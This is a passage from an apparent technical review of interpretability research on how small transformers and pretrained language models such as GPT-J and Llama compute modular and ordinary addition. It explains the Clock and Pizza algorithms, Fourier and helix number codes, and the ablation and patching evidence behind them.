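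The evidence for this procedure starts with the embeddings, where only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength. The later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they got close matches to $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. One projection at $k=14$, for example, was roughly

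$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The identity in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are.

They also used ablation to test whether these frequencies matter. Removing any one of the five from the logits clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The five frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient for this network's accuracy.

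This analysis also helped explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In this network, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss while keeping only the five key frequencies, and found that the circular mechanism had formed gradually before that rise, between passes 1,400 and 9,400. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this kind of measurement.

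Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with modulus 59. In one version, they fixed the attention weights so that the MLP layer always received the equally weighted sum of the two embeddings. This network could not use attention to multiply the codes of $a$ and $b$, but it learned the task and also stored numbers on circles.

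They call its method the Pizza algorithm, because it works with points inside the circle instead of on the edge. It starts from the average of the two points. The standard identities for adding two cosines or two sines give

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb)=\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

$$\tfrac12(\sin wa+\sin wb)=\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\sin\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

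The average therefore lies along the direction of half the angle of the sum, at a distance of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre.

Half the angle is ambiguous when numbers wrap round. With modulus 59 and frequency 1, both 10+20 and 39+50 should give 30, but the average of 10 and 20 lies at 91.5 degrees, while the average of 39 and 50 lies at 271.5 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. The averages of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The region closer to that line than to any other answer's line is a pair of facing pizza slices, and the network has to give the same answer for both.

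Absolute values can do this. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. It doubles the angle, so points half a turn apart end up at the same place. Applied to the average, it gives

$$\tfrac12|\cos wa+\cos wb|-\tfrac12|\sin wa+\sin wb|\approx\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b))$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Comparing the resulting point with each answer $c$, as in the Clock algorithm, produces the score

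$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

An MLP layer can easily compute absolute values, because $|x|$ is the sum of the outputs of two ReLU neurons, one receiving $x$ and the other $-x$. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks combine neurons in a more complicated way than this, but produce the same output pattern.

The extra factor is also the method's weakness. Take $a=30$ and $b=0$, again with modulus 59 and frequency 1. The two points lie almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, and

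$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{30\pi}{59}\right)\right|\approx 0.027$$

The answer 30 still has the highest score, but its lead over 29 and 31 is about 32 times smaller than it is for 10+20, so a little noise can reverse the order. With an even modulus, the method fails completely for some pairs. On a circle with 12 marks, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

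Using several frequencies solves the problem because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The factor for 30 and 0, for example, is 0.999 at frequency 2. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of problems right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right.

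### Telling the two apart

A standard network with learned attention behaved differently. Zhong and colleagues developed two measurements to compare the two designs.

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many problems. The gradients are the same in the Pizza algorithm, because the network uses only the average of the embeddings, but they generally differ in the Clock algorithm. There, changing the cosine entry of $a$ changes the logit at a rate of $\cos(w(b-c))$, while changing the cosine entry of $b$ changes it at a rate of $\cos(w(a-c))$.

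Distance irrelevance measures how weakly the logit of the right answer depends on $a-b$. It is the typical spread of that logit among pairs $(a,b)$ with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that $a-b$ determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and a value near 1 means that the logit barely depends on $a-b$.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
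|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with six dimensions of the embeddings kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The high gradient symmetry under constant attention is weak evidence by itself, because a network that receives only a sum can hardly treat the two inputs differently. The low figure for learned attention is more informative, because it shows that this network's computation depends on the two embeddings separately.

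Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention the Clock algorithm. The change between them was fairly sharp and came at a higher share of learned attention in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that one network can use both methods on different circles. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The embeddings of the others included lines and more complicated curves, and the researchers left it to later work to explain how those networks add.

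A good fit to one formula does not rule out the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial outputs from each formula and found that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in Pizza outputs, and vice versa. This figure follows from the extra factor, whose average over all differences is about $2/\pi$ and whose average square is about $1/2$. The explained share is then

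$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx 0.81$$

A more informative test is whether adding the Pizza formula improves the fit. In the networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained with modulus 31, it improved the explained share by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza outputs. The networks' distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. By these measures the outputs are clearly Clock-like, but outputs alone do not show which steps produced them.

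### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP layer in a constant-attention network doubles the angle. They also used modulus 59 and 512 neurons. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and each has its own phase $\phi$, the angle at which it responds most strongly. Write $u=w(a+b)/2$ for half the angle of the sum. Leaving aside the factor for $a-b$, the neuron's activation is

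$$\text{ReLU}(\cos(u-\phi))$$

A neuron with input phase $\phi$ has output weights that peak at the angle $2\phi$, so a neuron that responds most strongly to 40 degrees most strongly promotes answers at 80 degrees. The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron.

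With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the cosine part of the output is

$$I(u)=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos(u-\phi))\cos(2\phi)\,d\phi$$

To calculate it, measure each phase from $u$ by setting $\theta=\phi-u$. Then

$$\cos(2\phi)=\cos(2u)\cos(2\theta)-\sin(2u)\sin(2\theta)$$

The ReLU leaves only the half of the circle where $\cos\theta$ is positive, from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$. On that interval $\cos\theta$ is symmetric about zero and $\sin 2\theta$ is antisymmetric, so the sine term cancels out. What remains is

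$$I(u)=\cos(2u)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta$$

Since $\cos\theta\cos2\theta=\tfrac12(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)$, the integral is

$$\left[\tfrac12\sin\theta+\tfrac16\sin3\theta\right]_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}=1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$$

so $I(u)=\tfrac23\cos(2u)$. Using $\sin(2\phi)$ in place of $\cos(2\phi)$ gives $\tfrac23\sin(2u)$ in the same way. Because $2u=w(a+b)$, these are the two coordinates of the sum on its circle. No neuron multiplies anything, and each one only applies a ReLU to a weighted sum.

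The factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ multiplies the activation of every neuron by the same amount. If it is negative, the neurons on the opposite side of the circle become active, which moves $u$ by half a turn and $2u$ by a full turn. The sign therefore does not affect the answer, which is why the Pizza score contains an absolute value.

The estimate is good even with few neurons. At $u=0$ the exact value is 0.667, and eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785 while sixteen give 0.693. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians, which corresponds to over 100 neurons. The gaps were uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians.

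When they ran every problem, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent at the network's four frequencies. They also derived an upper bound on this error from the weights, without running the problems. A bound below 100 per cent is informative about the layer, and theirs ranged from 48 to 70 per cent. These bounds are far above the measured errors, and they attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from unevenly spaced neurons partly cancel.

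They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks gave 358 pairs of network and frequency, and in 82 per cent of the pairs all the measured errors were below 10 per cent. The integral therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all.

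He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in networks with no attention layer. They then replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. With modulus 23, the network still got every problem right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and evenly spread phases cancel the contribution of $x$, so the output depends on the absolute value, as in the simple version of the Pizza algorithm.

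The version with $x^2$ shows what the dependence on $a-b$ does to the final answer. Its factor is $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, and the score expands to

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

If all frequencies contribute equally, the logits have a peak at the right answer and false peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3+10 modulo 23, the highest peak would be at 13, with the false peaks at 6 and 20. He et al. prove that training can still make the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired by scaling up all the weights.

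Yip and colleagues found a complication in their own networks. Although constant attention should lead to the Pizza algorithm, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the full logits of their main network and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. The cause is a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

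When $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to −1, so this term supports the right answer exactly where the Pizza score is weak. This corrects the weakness, so the network's outputs look like those of a Clock. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues measured still depended strongly on $a-b$, so the strength of the correction varies between networks.

The original evidence for the Clock algorithm therefore rules out an uncorrected Pizza algorithm but not a corrected one. In an uncorrected Pizza algorithm, $\cos(w(a+b))$ would explain about 81 per cent of the variance in the MLP projections, but Nanda and colleagues found that it explained 93 to 98 per cent.

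### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same plan in two ways, and calls that plan an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

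A neuron can select an exact coset if its frequency and the modulus have a common factor. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, its response repeats every 6 numbers, so it is the same for 0, 6 and 12. A prime modulus has no such frequencies. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks with composite moduli to learn to apply the theorem exactly, but often only one of a network's frequencies fitted it. Neurons with frequencies that fitted the theorem behaved in much the same way as the others, which led the researchers to a looser idea.

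A small example with modulus 13 shows how it works. The response of a neuron with frequency 5 to the number $c$ is $\cos(2\pi\cdot5c/13)$, which jumps up and down as you count. But 5×8=40, which is one more than a multiple of 13, so each step of 8 moves the neuron by just a thirteenth of a turn. In steps of 8, the numbers run 0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1 and so on, and the response changes smoothly:

| Steps of 8 from 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
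|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Response | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The neuron responds positively to these seven numbers, which form an approximate coset. They are close together when you count in steps of 8, though they don't share a remainder. Relabelling each number by its position in this order turns the neuron's response into a wave with frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues call this relabelling "remapping". After remapping, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs look alike.

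Combining frequencies then narrows down the answer. Suppose the right answer is 0. Frequency 5 alone gives the wrong answers 5 and 8 a score of 0.89. Adding the scores from frequency 1 raises the right answer's score to 2 and leaves no wrong answer above 0.69.

The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for randomly chosen frequencies. For modulus 113, the bound gives four frequencies for at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of the maximum. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

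The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, constant and learned attention, many training settings, and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, single-frequency waves in $a$ and $b$ fitted the preactivations very well. Replacing the neurons in every layer of the MLPs with such waves kept accuracy at 100 per cent across many settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. With modulus 66, networks of every design tended to use frequencies that select exact cosets.

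The tests support the claim that these networks share a structure, but part of the claim is true by definition. An approximate coset can contain any number of neighbours in the remapped order, so the numbers that activate a single-frequency neuron always form one. The empirical findings are that neurons follow single frequencies and that networks with learned embeddings need only a few frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the Clock analysis to modular multiplication, nevertheless treats the approximate theorem as having unified all the known addition algorithms.

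### The shape of the combined code

Most of the same team later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks match even in their first-layer preactivations. They model each preactivation as

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. If the phases are equal, this expands to

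$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron at that frequency then depends on the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Across all input pairs, these coordinates fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the neurons retain all four coordinates of the original points, and the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with one circle for each input. A true Clock code at this stage would place all pairs with the same modular sum at one point on a single circle, which is impossible under the model.

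The researchers examined hundreds of trained networks with modulus 59. They compared constant attention, learned attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, and an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side. In the examples they analysed in detail, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variation at a given frequency for the first three designs, as a disc requires. These examples included a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only the MLP with side-by-side inputs formed a torus.

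They checked the result with persistent homology, a method for counting holes in a cloud of points. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. They tested 100 networks of each design at each depth from one to three layers, and the first layers mostly had the predicted shapes. Closer to the output, the shapes in all the designs became more like a circle representing the answer.

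With constant attention, a disc is almost inevitable because the MLP layer receives only the sum of the two embeddings. Learned attention could multiply the codes before that layer, as the original account proposed, so finding a disc there is good evidence against that account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is theoretically possible but does not arise naturally in practice. Their conclusion covers the designs and training settings they tried. The disc doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different gradient symmetry in the two designs. The difference may arise because changing an embedding also changes the attention weights when attention is learned, whereas the Pizza network's attention weights are fixed.

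Whether all these networks use one algorithm depends on the level of description. They all use several frequencies, each favouring some answers, and add the results. But the first layer's shape is a disc in most networks and a torus in some. Individual operations also differ. A network may multiply its inputs or apply a ReLU to their sum, and it may or may not correct the weak cases with a second frequency.

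A more abstract description covers more networks but makes fewer predictions about each. The Pizza formula predicts that a single circle will fail on 30+0 modulo 59, and the experiments with isolated circles confirmed failures of this kind. The approximate remainder theorem does not make this prediction. Predicting where a network will make mistakes, or what will happen after a change to one neuron, requires the lower-level description.

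## From two number codes to the code of their sum: the representation-based account of language models

A language model that stores 36 and 59 on circles still has to turn the two codes into an answer. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how a pretrained model does this. They took GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, so every answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model got 99.74 per cent of new questions right.

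### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see when the answer forms. They applied the model's output layer to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it. The researchers take this gradual improvement as a sign that the model calculates the answer, since a memorised one would more likely appear in a single step.

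They then used the same technique on the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15+93=108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the attention part of layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 and by 10. Many other layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues call the contributions based on evenness or remainders "classification" and those based on closeness to the answer "approximation".

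A Fourier transform separates the two, because slow waves over the possible answers indicate size and fast waves indicate remainders. They put the boundary at a period of about 10, with period 10 itself among the fast waves. To remove a set of waves, they replaced each layer's output with the closest vector that adds nothing to the logits at those frequencies. The model's accuracy then changed as follows:

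| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low frequencies (size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High frequencies (remainders) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors fit this interpretation. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in attention, all the errors were smaller than 6.

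MLP layers therefore mainly estimate size, and attention layers mainly supply remainders. Removing high frequencies from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when attention is intact, but by about 51 points when the attention layers' high frequencies have also been removed, so the MLP layers must carry remainders too. The filter acts only on each layer's direct contribution to the logits, so it shows which layers write remainders there, but different layers may compute them.

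Pretraining on ordinary text made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it reached only 94.44 per cent accuracy, its errors were never larger than 2, and its spectra had no peaks at short periods. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 53.95 per cent from random weights, but 100 per cent in all five training runs when it was given fixed, pretrained number embeddings.

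This shows that pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition, but it doesn't show that the circles are the useful part, because the embeddings also contain everything else the model has learned about numbers. The spectra are even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution*, by the same four researchers and a new co-author, lists their own 2024 study among those that had inferred too much from Fourier peaks. That criticism doesn't apply to the filtering experiments, which changed the model's activations and measured its answers.

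### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without fine-tuning them. They tested three on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They did most of their analysis on GPT-J because its MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's. They propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It encodes a and b as helices at their own tokens.
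2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a+b, with some help from attention.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits.

For 36+59, the third stage has to produce these angles:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
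| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |

Adding angles needs no separate step for carrying. When the units add up to 15, the angle at period 100 already includes the extra ten. But the four circles are not enough for sums of 100 or more, because 139 has the same position as 39 on all of them. For these sums, the model also needs the line or a longer period.

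The earlier patching experiments with fitted helices support the first stage. For the other stages, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the residual stream at the last token with three helices, for a, b and a+b, which together use 27 functions. They patched these fits into the model and compared them with the first 27 PCA components of the real activations. At some layers, the a+b helix alone, with only nine functions, did better than the 27 PCA components. PCA components are chosen without regard to their effect on the answer, so the comparison suggests that the helix isolates much of what affects the answer.

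They take this as compelling evidence for the whole procedure. It is good evidence that GPT-J forms a circular code of the sum and uses it, but any method of addition that stores its result on circles would produce the same code. The evidence for individual components therefore matters more for identifying the procedure.

### Attention heads

Each attention layer in GPT-J has 16 heads, which move information between positions independently of one another. There are 448 heads in total, and patching just 20 of them at the last token gave 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 heads with two scores:

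$$c_{a,b}=\left(1-\frac{DE}{TE}\right)\frac{H(a,b)}{H(a,b,a+b)}$$

$$c_{a+b}=\frac{DE}{TE}\cdot\frac{H(a+b)}{H(a,b,a+b)}$$

$DE$ and $TE$ are the head's direct and total effects, and $H$ is the effect that remains when fitted helices for the numbers in brackets replace the head's output. If 10 per cent of a head's effect reaches the logits directly, and the helices for a and b reproduce 90 per cent of the effect that all three helices reproduce, the head's first score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This suggests that the head passes the two inputs on to later layers.

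| What the head outputs | Number | Usual layers | Where it gets its information | What it mainly affects |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Helices for a and b | 11 | 9–14 | tokens a and b | later MLP layers |
| Helix for a+b | 5 | 24–26 | last token | logits |
| All three helices | 4 | 15–18 | tokens a and b, last token | later MLP layers |

To test this sorting, they let the first group output only helices for a and b, and let the second group affect only the logits. The 20 heads kept almost 80 per cent of their effect. When they also forced the four mixed heads into one of the two groups, the heads still kept 70 per cent. Of the heads, only the mixed ones could be helping to create the code of the sum, so the MLP layers must do most of that work.

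The five late heads may also help explain the earlier result on GPT-2-XL. They take their input from MLP layers and write the finished sum to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, its attention layers could supply remainders that MLP layers had already computed.

### MLP layers and neurons

Patching eleven of GPT-J's 28 MLP layers (14, 16 to 23, 26 and 27) achieves 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a+b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of these layers' effect passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect reaches the logits directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier layers build the code of the sum and the later ones convert it into an answer.

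They then looked at individual neurons. Patching each one would have taken too long, so they estimated its effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1 per cent of the total, and replaced all the others with their average activations. The model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts.

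The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall regularly with a, b and a+b, most often with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each preactivation as

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The first term is a straight line in $t$. Each cosine has a strength $c_{T,t}$ and a number $d_{T,t}$ at which it peaks. For example, suppose a neuron has only one cosine, with $t=a+b$, $T=10$ and $d=5$. Its preactivation is highest for sums that end in 5, such as 36+59, and lowest for sums that end in 0. With $t=a$ and $d=6$, it would be highest when the first number ends in 6. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, and gradient descent fits them to that neuron's preactivations.

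To test the formula, they replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones and again set all other neurons to their averages. The model performed roughly 75 per cent as well as it did with the real preactivations. If this ratio holds for the top 1 per cent of neurons, the model would complete about 60 per cent of the prompts. The formula is a good approximation, but it omits something necessary for solving many of the problems.

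The fits also support the boundary at layer 19. Most of the fitted strength is in the terms for a and for b in the earlier layers, and in the terms for a+b in the later ones.

### Errors of ten

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Failure to carry, which would turn 36+59 into 85, does not seem to be a frequent cause of the errors of −10. The units digits were not significantly more likely to add up to more than ten in these errors than in other errors, and with more than 400 errors of −10, a frequent carrying failure should have been visible.

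Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute these errors to the last stage. The strongest period in GPT-J's final logits is usually 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

The helix itself predicts this pattern. Suppose each possible answer $c$ gets a score that counts the four circles equally and leaves out the line:

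$$S(c)=\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(c-95)\right)$$

The right answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they match 95 on three circles and are 36 degrees away on the fourth. The number 195 also scores 4, so something else must separate it from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons promote answers in a pattern with period 200, which could do this.

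Zhou and colleagues found similar errors in other models, on numbers up to 260. Most wrong answers differed from the right one by a multiple of 10: 93 per cent for GPT-J, 73 per cent for the small model Phi-2, 87 per cent for PaLM-2 and 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the last three, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, these errors are weak evidence of circular codes, because any method that handles the last digit separately and reliably would make the same kind of error.

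### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J makes the code of a+b from the codes of a and b. In layers 14 to 18, the formula for preactivations describes the input to the neurons, and the helix for a+b describes the output of the layer. Neither fit covers the steps in between, which are the nonlinearity and the sum over thousands of neurons.

The nonlinearity must do essential work here. If a preactivation contains only terms for a and for b, it is a function of a plus a function of b. Adding up many such preactivations gives another function of the same kind, and $\cos(x+y)$ is not one. (Here $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two numbers on one circle.) A curved nonlinearity can supply the missing products. If neurons squared their preactivations, for example, two of them would be enough:

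$$(\cos x+\cos y)^2-(\sin x+\sin y)^2=2\cos(x+y)+\cos 2x+\cos 2y$$

The first term on the right is the cosine of the sum's angle. The other two depend on one number each, so other neurons could cancel them. GPT-J's neurons do not square their inputs, and this method is only one of many possible solutions. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention another, the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in small networks, but their results do not show which of these, if any, GPT-J uses.

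### Llama and its gated neurons

The account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. Fitted helices for the two input numbers work in this model, but patching the last token with the helix for a+b has a weaker effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because of its gated MLP layers, but they did not investigate further.

A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the result by the other. If one sum depended on a and the other on b, the neuron could multiply the two codes directly, as the Clock algorithm requires. Gating should therefore make a Clock easier to build, so the weaker result in Llama is somewhat surprising.

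*Arithmetic in the Wild* comes closer to identifying the missing step in this model. It locates the main calculation in the MLP of layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the others in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent, and most of the added errors were on problems with two large numbers.

The activation of each of the 28 neurons repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. It takes more than one neuron to produce the right angle. For 18+4, the outputs of the neurons at one period add up to a vector that points to the position of 22 on that circle.

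Some of these neurons multiply separate inputs. In questions such as "What time will it be in four hours?", about 17 of the 28 have one weighted sum that depends on the starting time and another that depends on the number of hours. But in plain sums such as 36+59, both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons. The researchers also could not cleanly change one number before layer 18 without disturbing the other. Swapping the directions for a single number had the intended effect in only 62 to 64 per cent of cases, so some mixing may have happened in earlier layers. The study identifies the neurons that write the sum's angle, but it does not derive that angle from their weights.

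To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama computes 6+8=14 with the same neurons and decimal periods as in ordinary addition, and later layers turn 14 into February. Llama also stores the months on a circle with 12 positions, but it does not add on that circle, so finding a circle in a model is not enough to infer that the model calculates with it. When the relevant part of the activation was copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model answered with the number (14, or sometimes 114) in over 60 per cent of cases, and never with a month.

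### Models that write one digit at a time

Every experiment on GPT-J used sums that fit in one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which has a separate token for each digit, must need extra steps to combine the digits. Larger models may also learn different methods.

According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), such a model must work out three things for each digit it writes, namely the sum of the digits in that column, the carry from the column to its right, and the resulting digit. In 36+59, the tens column adds up to 8 and receives a carry of 1, which gives 9. The model writes the 9 first, so it must determine the carry from 6+9 before it writes the 5. In the account of GPT-J, the carry is never a separate quantity, because the angle at period 100 includes it. Such a model could still use a helix for each digit, but the four stages would not fully describe its method.

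### What the name "Clock" covers

In the small networks, the Clock algorithm was a specific calculation that multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the name more broadly, mainly to mean that the model turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a+b and gets the answer from it. Their evidence from GPT-J supports this broad claim well. The codes occur in the expected places and order, and replacing real activations with fitted ones preserves much of the model's performance. For Pythia and Llama, they show the codes but not the components that produce them.

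The evidence does not support the narrower claim that GPT-J multiplies sines and cosines, because the Pizza algorithm also produces the angle of the sum but computes it from the average of the two points. *Addition in Four Movements* rightly describes mid-sized models only as "proposed" to use a Clock.

An experiment could help show whether GPT-J multiplies the codes of the two numbers or works from their average. The numbers 31 and 56 lie opposite each other on the circle with period 10, as do any two numbers whose last digits differ by 5. Their average is the centre of the circle, which contains no information about the sum. Measuring ordinary accuracy would not be enough, because the model could still get the last digit from periods 2 and 5 together. The experiment would have to leave only the period-10 circle in the codes of the two numbers and check whether the sum's angle at period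 10 still forms. The angle should form for 31+56 as well as for 36+59 if GPT-J multiplies the codes, but should not form for 31+56 if it works from the average.

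## Addition as parallel steps: heuristic neurons and lookup tables

Researchers can study a model's computational steps without first assuming how it encodes numbers. They find the neurons that affect the answer, record which problems activate each one, and check which answers it promotes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, to find out whether language models learn a general procedure, such as column addition, or memorise problems from their training data.

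### Finding the neurons

They used problems with two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, and kept those with a single-token answer. To find the parts of the model that matter, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, copying its output from an unrelated problem such as 21+17 into a run on 226−68. If $r$ is the original answer and $r'$ the other one, the component's effect is

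$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

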